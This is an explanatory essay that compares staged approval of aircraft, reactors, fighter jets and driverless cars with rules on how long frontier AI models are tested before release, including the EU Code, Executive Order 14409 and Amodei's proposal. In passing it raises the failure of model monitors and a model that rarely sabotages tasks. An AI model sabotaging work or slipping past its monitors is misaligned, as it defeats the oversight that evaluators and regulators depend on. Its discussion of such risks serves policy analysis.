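An airline can't carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft until a regulator has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which safety rules apply and how to show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then analyses the design, tests parts on the ground and flies prototypes, and FAA pilots fly them too. The FAA says certification typically takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a new version of an existing one.

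The last test flights imitate airline service. For an aircraft with a new type of jet engine, they must total at least 300 hours. That is far too few to show that the aircraft meets the target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so the FAA has to rely mainly on analysis and on tests of individual parts. If that analysis is wrong, it can order repairs or ground the fleet.

Regulators allowed twin-engine aircraft to fly farther from airports in stages. If one engine fails, the other has to keep the aircraft flying until it reaches an airport. From 1953, American rules generally kept twins within 60 minutes of an airport. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. Airlines normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft to get approval for 120 minutes, and a year of operating at 120 to get 180. Across all airlines, the engines also had to average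 no more than roughly one in-flight shutdown per 20,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit, and one per 50,000 for 180.

Suppose that engines just meet the stricter standard on a ten-hour flight. The chance that either one stops is 2 × 10/50,000, or one in 2,500. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 3/50,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

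(2 × 10/50,000) × (3/50,000) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

or about one flight in 42 million. The same calculation for a two-hour diversion, with engines that just meet the looser standard, gives one in 10 million. Aircraft could therefore fly further from airports at less risk, because the FAA extended the limit only for more reliable engines.

The weak assumption here is that failures are independent, and it is also the weak assumption when an AI developer combines a model with a monitor. In 1983 mechanics left the same seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped during one flight. The crew restarted one and landed. Airlines that fly twin-engine planes on long routes must now avoid assigning one mechanic to do the same work on both engines.

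Boeing wanted its 777 to have the 180-minute limit from its first day in service, when it would have no service record. The FAA agreed to accept tests instead, including 1,000 flights by a test aircraft and 3,000 simulated flights by an engine on the ground. The FAA certified the 777 on April 19, 1995, and approved it for 180 minutes on May 30. United Airlines began passenger flights on June 7.

A thousand flights were too few to measure the engines' shutdown rate. Even at five hours each, they would have totaled only 10,000 engine hours, and engines that just met the standard would probably have run that long without a shutdown. Much of the FAA's confidence came from experience with earlier twin-engine jets, because Boeing also had to show that it had dealt with the causes of their failures. The approach mostly worked, but in 1997 wear in the engine gearboxes led British Airways to take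 its 777s off transatlantic routes for a time.

Safety analysis can be badly wrong, as it was for Boeing's next new aircraft, the 787. Boeing had estimated that the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours, two batteries failed within nine days. That is one failure in 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the estimated maximum rate. Only 50 of the aircraft were in service and nobody had died when the FAA grounded them. They stayed grounded for about three months while Boeing redesigned the battery system.

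### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went through about five years of certification, and the FAA still missed a fatal fault. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In Boeing's original safety assessment, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees.

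On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading set off the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned airlines but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, even though it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, the same fault caused an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

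A longer certification would probably not have prevented the crashes, since the FAA staff who might have objected were working from an out-of-date description of the software. A rule requiring the relevant tests to be repeated after a late change would have been more useful. AI evaluators face the same problem when they test one checkpoint and the developer releases another. Plans to learn from use can also fail if regulators don't act on what they learn. In the months between the crashes, the FAA knew about the fault and could have grounded the aircraft, but did not.

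### The F-35 and the cost of building before testing ends

In weapons procurement, concurrency means producing a system while developers are still designing and testing it. The best-known case is the F-35 fighter, which the US began buying in 2007. Military crews did not finish its initial operational tests, which assess a weapon under realistic combat conditions, until 2023. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, called the early start "acquisition malpractice".

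The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in March 2013 that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before developmental flight testing ended. It estimated that reworking aircraft from the first ten production contracts would cost about $1.7 billion. On those figures, rework would add only a few percent to the price of the aircraft, which makes concurrency look like a reasonable risk.

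The refits were only part of the cost. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) warned that testing delays could add more than a billion dollars to development costs, and urged the Pentagon to finish developmental testing before making large new investments. Production continued, and by 2022 the Pentagon was acquiring up to 152 aircraft a year. Defense One (2022) reported GAO's warning that each aircraft built before operational testing ended raised the likely cost of refits. Much of the delay arose because contractors had not finished a flight simulator that testers needed. Reason quotes GAO's warning that the Pentagon would have bought a third of all its F-35s before deciding that the aircraft was ready for full production. GAO counted 826 unresolved deficiencies at the time.

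Some early F-35s may never get all the later improvements. The watchdog group POGO estimated in *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* that, in the best case, 108 early Air Force jets would stay in an outdated configuration. GAO did not endorse this estimate.

The same problem returned with Technology Refresh 3, an upgrade to the jet's computers and software. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, built jets with the new hardware before the software worked. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, and then accepted them with reduced software. Defense One (2025) reported that combat-capable versions would arrive in 2026, three years late. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lockheed kept building during the pause and that the new jets went straight into storage. The halt protected pilots from unfinished aircraft but did not reduce the number that would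 need work later.

A serious argument for concurrency is that delay also costs money and leaves forces with older equipment. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) found that the programme's estimated procurement cost had risen by $13.4 billion since 2019, partly because the Pentagon had spread its purchases over more years. That is far more than the $1.7 billion for refits, although GAO did not say how much of the increase came from slower buying. The early aircraft were also useful. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015 and used the aircraft in a strike in 2018, five years before operational testing ended.

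The figures support some overlap, but less than the Pentagon accepted. Testers need a few aircraft and pilots learn from a few more, but neither purpose requires 152 a year. In September 2025, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* put acquisition costs at $89.5 billion above the 2012 estimate and reported that some new aircraft still did not fully meet specifications. Concurrency caused only part of the cost increase.

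### How operators start a nuclear reactor

The operator of a new reactor starts it in stages separated by hold points, where work stops until somebody has reviewed the results so far. The table shows how this worked at Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia.

| Stage | Date | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to load fuel | August 3, 2022 | The finished plant meets the criteria in its licence. Pumps, valves and safety systems work without fuel. |
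| Fuel loading | October 2022 | Instruments can detect the start of a chain reaction, and control rods drop into the core quickly enough to stop one. |
| First chain reaction, then tests at up to about 5% of full power | From March 6, 2023 | The core behaves as the designers calculated, including how strongly the rods and rising temperatures slow the reaction. |
| Increases through levels near 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | First electricity on April 1, full power on May 29 | Heat spreads through the core as predicted, and the plant copes with sudden shutdowns and loss of demand. |
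| Commercial operation | July 31, 2023 | The test programme is complete. |

The whole sequence took about nine and a half months from fuel loading. No law fixed that length. Each stage ended when the measurements matched the predictions, and problems made some stages longer. Early in 2023, for example, the operator found a vibrating pipe in the cooling system and added supports before starting the chain reaction.

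It was a good time to find the problem, because fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive and the dangerous waste products build up as the reactor runs. A reactor also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6% or 7% of its previous power. If it was running at 5% of full power, the leftover heat is only about 0.3% of full power, which makes a cooling failure much easier to survive. Low-power tests therefore use the real reactor but can do much less harm if they go badly.

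Some reactor testing overlaps with use. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 began supplying electricity to the grid in March 2022, while it was still being tested. The Finnish regulator had to approve its fuel loading, its first chain reaction and later increases in power. In October 2022, after the reactor had reached full power, inspectors found cracks in its feedwater pumps. Repairs and investigation delayed regular production until April 2023. For customers who bought power during the tests, the worst result was losing some of that supply.

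The Chernobyl disaster shows what can happen when an operator skips a hold point. In December 1983 the plant put its fourth reactor into service without having shown that a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. Staff were trying that test again on April 26, 1986, when the reactor exploded. The reactor was running at only about 6% of full power, but the design was unstable at low power and the core held waste products from more than two years of operation. The operator had postponed the test for so long that low power was no longer safe for it.

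### California's permits for driverless cars

California uses a sequence of permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV introduced the sequence years ago and added fixed distances in April 2026, in rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. A manufacturer first tests away from the public, in conditions as close as practicable to those on the roads it plans to use. It then has to complete these steps:

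| Step | Minimum for cars | Minimum for heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on public roads with a safety driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Tests on public roads without a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Further tests before a major change to the approved operating conditions | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a truck manufacturer can drive outside California for up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each step if it reports the results. This isn't allowed for cars, because the DMV considers streets like San Francisco's too complex for testing elsewhere to be a substitute. Manufacturers can't charge passengers until they finish testing. For driverless tests, they need a link to remote staff and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicle.

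To get a deployment permit, the manufacturer submits its test data and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, the permit covers only a stated set of roads and conditions, and the vehicle must be unable to drive itself outside them. Seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation, require an amended permit, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). To charge for rides, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

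The distances are far too short to prove that the cars are safe. Even 100,000 miles is about a fortieth of the injury-free distance a company would need to show that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department took the figure of 50,000 from the test records of companies it had already approved, and that it will not rely on mileage alone. The mileage requirement keeps out inexperienced applicants, and the safety case is supposed to show that the cars are safe.

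### The suspension of Cruise

Under the older version of these rules, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time, starting on August 10, 2023. Cruise already offered paid driverless rides in parts of the city at night, and free ones across the city at any hour. One commissioner acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to compare the vehicles with human drivers, according to the commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023). San Francisco had asked for safety requirements before any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

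A Cruise car collided with a fire engine a week later, on August 17. Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* reports that the DMV then asked the company to halve its fleet. According to a DMV statement that the local news site Mission Local published in full, Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night during the DMV's investigation.

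On October 2 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with the person still underneath and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met with officials on October 3 and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The officials learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

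The accident happened under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended its driverless testing, reasoning that the test cars might behave the same way. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test with safety drivers and could apply to have its permits restored once it had met the department's requirements. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software to correct how they responded to such collisions. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Waymo kept operating throughout.

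Staging worked in that it let the regulator cut the fleet, remove the riskiest permits and leave the safest one in place. But it did not prevent the injury, and cutting the fleet did not protect people from the cars that remained. The three-week gap shows how much the DMV relied on the company to report its own faults. The 2026 rules require more data from manufacturers and let the DMV limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's vehicles operate.

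### What made overlap workable

In the successful cases, exposure rose in steps, a defined test came before each step, somebody could stop the process, and engineers could repair machines already in use. The F-35 programme was weakest on the first two of these.

| Practice | How exposure rose | What opened the next step | What happened after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine flights | 60, 120, then 180 minutes from an airport | A service record and a low rate of engine shutdowns | Airlines flew closer to airports until engineers had fixed it |
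| Reactors | Fuel, low power, then higher levels | Measurements that matched predictions | The operator held or reduced power |
| Driverless cars | Safety driver, no driver, paying passengers | Test data and a permit | The DMV cut the fleet, then suspended permits |
| F-35 | Larger orders, mostly on schedule | Often nothing, because orders came before test results | Refits, storage and a year without deliveries |

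AI companies usually expand a release by adding users. This is more like adding cars to a fleet than raising a reactor's power, because the model is as capable with 50 users as with 50 million. Limiting what each copy can do would be closer to running a reactor at low power. A company could begin with short sessions, no internet access and few tools, then remove one limit at a time after testing. These limits could have a large effect, since AISI found that a small token budget alone restricts models to much shorter cybersecurity tasks. They would be less effective against users who split a long task into several short ones.

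AI developers also can't wait for a service record as airlines did. Companies replace their models so often that most would be replaced before they finished a required year of limited use. Developers therefore have to rely on tests and on the record of earlier models, as Boeing did with the 777. That record is most useful if the developer knows why earlier models failed and can show that it removed the cause. AI researchers can seldom do this as well as engine makers, because they often can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular part.

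Hosted AI is easier to repair than any of these machines. A provider can update one model for every user within hours, while each F-35 has to go into a workshop. But Cruise's software recall couldn't help the pedestrian who had already been injured, and a new classifier can't take back an exploit that somebody already has. Being able to repair faults makes it reasonable to overlap testing with deployment when the first failure is tolerable.

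### Amodei's proposal to regulate AI like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that governments should regulate frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. He had previously favoured transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too vague for anyone to write good tests into law. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty.

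Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in those areas. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

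The essay's plan sets no minimum length for testing, much like aircraft certification, which ends when the manufacturer has met the requirements. Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period is separate. The essay's plan would let the government stop a release, but it doesn't describe a sequence of limited approvals like those for twin-engine flights. It would also rely largely on the security requirements to address the danger during internal use.

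A common objection is that AI has no settled standard of failure. Regulators could count engine shutdowns and set a limit because an engine either stops or keeps running. For AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the measurement methods, the thresholds and the organisations to carry out assessments mostly do not exist yet. It mainly criticises a framework from OpenAI, but Amodei's plan depends on the same things. He acknowledges some of the difficulty, writing that in Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, a fixed list of requirements can direct nearly all the compliance work to things that matter little while leaving out major risks.

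The history of engineering suggests that regulators can start regulating before standards are complete. The American government issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, decades before anyone set a target of one failure in a billion hours. Covington points out that California still doesn't define the "unreasonable risk" that allows the DMV to suspend a driverless-car permit, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits without a definition. Starting early makes decisions less predictable, as with the unexplained export-control order against Fable 5. Amodei wants safeguards against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, but those safeguards would be hard to enforce without clearer standards.

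David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposed the proposal for different reasons. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he thinks an AI agency would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks meant the DMV comparison as an insult, but California's DMV supervises a growing driverless car industry. His worry about queues is more plausible. An agency with too few testers could delay a model for months without learning anything about it. Amodei makes a similar complaint about drug approval, which he expects AI to overload.

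Critics also object that the rule would favour incumbents, including Anthropic. A fixed testing cost matters less to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue than to a new competitor, and established companies have staff who know how to pass the tests. The computing threshold would exempt small developers, and anyone who can afford to train a model above it can probably afford some testing. But a newcomer might run out of money while waiting in a long queue, while an established company could keep selling its previous model.

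Aircraft certification favours incumbents in a less obvious way. Because the FAA approves a new version of an old design faster than a new type, Boeing had a reason to keep modifying the 737, which first flew in 1967, and to use software to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. Newcomers can't use this faster route because they have no old certificate to amend. If AI regulators require shorter tests for updates than for new models, established developers will have the same advantage, and a reason to describe large changes as small ones. Regulators could reduce both problems by measuring how much a model's abilities have changed and basing the amount of testing on that, whatever the developer calls the release.

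## The periods written into rules and standards

Amodei's plan would set no minimum testing time, but some existing rules give a number of days. A European code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and an American executive order offers the government up to 30 days with a new model. The two periods are almost the same length, because any 30 consecutive days include 20 to 22 weekdays, but only the European one is a minimum. A company could follow both without delaying the release of a finished model.

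### The European Union's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A company that follows the Code must finish a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market.

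The Code's appendix on resources for evaluation teams requires that they have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Another clause applies the same requirement to outside evaluators.

This wording leaves companies a lot of room. The period covers design and analysis as well as testing, and the Code doesn't define when it starts. A team could spend 12 working days preparing tests on an older model, five running them on the new one and three writing up the results, so only five of the 20 days would be spent with the new model. A company could also start the period at an early checkpoint while training continues. Several teams can work at once, so one four-week period could cover every risk.

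The Code has two exceptions to its requirement for outside testing. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, must find that it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant quick benchmarks, and must not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. Small increases in ability are acceptable if they don't materially raise the risk.

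This solves part of the problem that Boeing's 737 illustrates, because the exception depends on measurements rather than on whether the company calls the model an update. But the company does the measuring, and quick benchmarks reveal little about rare misbehaviour. A new flagship model will seldom qualify, since companies release flagships for their higher scores.

The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified outside evaluators and can't appoint any. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody suitable, it can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

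Companies must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, but the company must first file an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. The assessment still has to be complete before release, though the AI Office may have to rely on the interim report for three weeks afterwards before it sees the detailed test results.

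The Code requires less testing for internal use than for market release. Companies may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they need the full assessment only before market release and after certain later changes. Before release, they can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, and the 20 days do not apply to these.

The Code is voluntary, as its chairs, a group of independent experts, explain in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. The Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Most of the large American developers signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. The Code allows a company to spend less than 20 days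 on a particular test if it can argue that the shorter period was enough.

The first draft's clause on outside testing gave no such figure. It asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Dropping the requirement for outside evaluation was discussed during the drafting, but the final version kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies were therefore still contesting whether outsiders should test at all, let alone for how long.

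### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, drafted a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. One condition is that the company being tested must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators also fill in a checklist of possible conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist has large gaps. It covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the time, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

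He also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. This affects testing time, because an evaluator that needs three more weeks has to ask the company that will decide whether to invite it back. The evaluator may prefer to publish a cautious report on time rather than ask.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is meant to reduce this pressure. It calls for evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as its highly privileged staff. It also calls for companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and arrange funding that continues after an unwelcome finding, and it cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms companies should accept. The letter does not specify a number of days.

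An embedded evaluator of this kind would depend less on a short window before release. It could examine early checkpoints, prepare tests while training continued and monitor internal use. It would still need time with the final version and a company willing to wait for its results. The letter covers who may test and what they may see, but it contains no request for the power to delay a release.

### Executive Order 14409

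On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. A draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the AI industry asked for 14. The signed order allows "up to 30" days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, instructs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models for "up to 30 days before they plan to release such models" to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using its section on this framework to create a mandatory licence or other compulsory approval for new models.

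The period therefore runs before a limited release, and the public release may come much later. For Mythos Preview, which went to partners on April 7, the period would have begun on March 8 at the earliest. By then Anthropic's own staff had been using the model widely for 12 days. The order does not restrict internal use. Because it says "up to", three days of access would also fit its wording.

The order covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

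David Sacks, who later opposed Amodei's plan, defended the 30-day limit by arguing that companies could comply without delaying their releases. This assumed that the government would test a model while the company was still testing it. If a company needs 28 days for its own final tests, a 30-day government test that starts on the first day delays the release by two days. If the government has to wait until the company has installed safeguards on day 20, the delay is 22 days.

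The length of the government review mattered to companies because a longer one could delay a release. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to partners 42 days after wide internal use began, so a 30-day review could have fitted inside that period. A 90-day review starting on the same day as internal use would have lasted until May 25, delaying the partner release by almost seven weeks.

If the two sets of tests overlap, however, government testers get an unfinished model. Anthropic was still changing the training of Mythos Preview during those 42 days, and the AI Security Institute later found that a newer checkpoint was better at simulated attacks. Sacks's argument is therefore strongest if the government repeats its most important tests on the final version, which would take a few days if the tests were already running smoothly.

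The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. It adds that, under the voluntary approach, important developers may decline to take part and the government may define the covered models too narrowly. The order also relies on existing budgets, so agencies may have too few testers to use the 30 days well. A further concern is that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give attackers an attractive target.

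A second purpose of the window may be to let agencies, which get the model before the other partners, use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Judging by the slow repairs during Project Glasswing, 30 days would be enough to fix only some of those flaws. The draft's longer limit matches the 90 days the security industry usually waits before publishing a flaw. That practice would have been a better argument for the longer limit, although the match may be a coincidence.

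### The framework since August

The agencies finalised the framework in August 2026. The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have gone through the framework. They also have little information about how long the government has spent on any model.

In September, Politico reported a White House request that Britain's AI Security Institute get three new models only after American authorities had tested them, which may be a sign that the framework is in use. If the report is right, the US government was testing models before release and thought it important to go first. But this doesn't show that the tests followed the framework or lasted close to 30 days. Asking the institute to wait could also reduce the total amount of testing before release, because two evaluators who might have worked at the same time would have to take turns.

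The government also has powers outside the framework. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Knowing that the government can interrupt their sales may encourage developers to volunteer models for review, even though the order does not require them to.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised how the framework works. Its main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

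The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard. These centres have secure facilities and experience with classified work, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The government would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

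The federation accepts that another assessor would take more time but considers this manageable. Whether it is manageable depends on when the assessor starts. Under the order, the access period follows the decision on whether a model is covered, and that decision has no time limit. If the research centre did its work before the access period, the whole process could take longer than 30 days. If it worked during the access period, the government's own testers would have less time.

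### CAISI's earlier agreements

The government had access to some models before the order, through agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the NIST body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave that body access to both companies' major new models before and after public release.

The agreements sensibly included access after release, which let testers finish slow work and return to a model when they had better methods. But they did not cover every frontier developer, require anyone to publish the results, or give CAISI the power to stop a release. In practice, CAISI had about a week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

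The 2026 order could give the government more than four times as long. But it puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives NIST only a consulting role. The extra time may therefore go to agencies that know more about cyberattacks but have less experience testing AI companies' unreleased models. Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements. The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment.

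### State laws without a clock

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a report on each model before or at release. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside evaluation or set a minimum testing time.

The largest developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, or pay up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't set a waiting period, but it could make a voluntary one enforceable. If a company wrote a 14-day wait into its framework and then released a model on day ten, the state could take it to court. The company could avoid this by removing the wait from its framework before the release, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

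New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Like California's law, the amended version requires disclosure and sets no minimum testing time. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

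The dropped New York clause would have given developers a legal reason to keep testing when early results were worrying, though it would not have set a number of days either. Under a disclosure law, developers must describe the risk they found, and the main pressure to delay release comes from how customers, investors and courts might react.

### China's filing before public release

China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Under rules in force since August 15, 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This is formally only a filing, but in practice companies wait for the authorities to accept it before a full public launch. The rules exempt research and internal use that provide no service to the public in mainland China.

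The rules for this procedure don't set a minimum or maximum time for testing the model. Related rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to register a complete application. This limit covers only the paperwork and excludes the time a company spends preparing its tests or answering questions about an incomplete application.

Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, gives some idea of the wait in the first round. Baidu introduced it to invited users on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the public on August 31 after receiving approval. That was 168 days after the introduction but only 16 days after the new rules took effect. The official review could have taken anywhere from 16 to 168 days, because Baidu may have been working with regulators before August. One early case is also a poor guide to how long later applicants have waited.

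The tests need not take months. Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check the answers to a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A person who spent two minutes on each answer would finish 1,000 in about 33 hours. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, and violations of privacy and other rights.

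This test works for common faults in a chatbot. It would reveal almost nothing about a model that sabotages one task in 100,000, and it isn't designed to measure whether an agent can attack a company network. A long wait for approval therefore doesn't mean that China tests more thoroughly for the dangers that concern Western evaluators. The extra months may go on paperwork or on adjusting what the model says about politics.

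### Whether the numbers rest on evidence

| Rule | Period | What it applies to | When it starts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluation | At least 20 business days, as an example | Design, running and analysis of tests | Not defined | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law |
| EU Code, full report | Up to 15 business days late | Paperwork, with the model already on sale | Market release | Same |
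| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Government access before release to other trusted partners | Counted back from the planned release | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No minimum | Public report on the model | Due by release | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | No minimum | Public report on the model | Due by release | Binding from January 1, 2027 |
| China's algorithm registration | Up to 30 working days | Officials' handling of an application | Complete application | Binding |

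Of these periods, the EU's 20 days is the most plausibly based on how testing works. The Code lists the tasks the time is for and allows more time for unfamiliar methods. The length is also plausible, since the AI Security Institute's automated tests take up to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and its closer follow-up takes another one or two, for a total of about four weeks. However, 20 days would have been too short for the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

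The Code does not explain why it chose 20 business days instead of 15 or 30. Its other periods in business days (5, 15 and 30) are also all whole working weeks. It also uses 20 business days as its example for a public search for evaluators, which is unrelated to how quickly tests find faults. The figure looks like a reasonable expert estimate rounded to a convenient length.

The experts had little to measure the testing period against. Stanford University researcher Anka Reuel was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), she says that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems grow more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to tell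 from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Nobody can calculate how many days of testing are enough without knowing how well the test predicts real behaviour.

The American figure looks much more like a negotiated compromise. Between the 90-day draft and the 30-day order, the government reduced the potential delay it was willing to ask companies to accept, but the tests it might run did not become three times faster. Sacks also defended the final number as a way to avoid delay. That is a legitimate concern, and a maximum protects companies from an agency that never finishes, but how long testers need is a separate question.

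The FDA could explain its two months of follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines by how soon harmful immune reactions usually appear. Neither the Code nor the executive order has a comparable explanation for its period, so the similar lengths of those two periods are not independent confirmation that a month is right.

A negotiated number can still be useful. An evaluator offered three days can point to the Code's 20 days and ask the company to justify the difference, which is harder when a rule only uses a word like "sufficient". The company then has to defend its choice to the AI Office.

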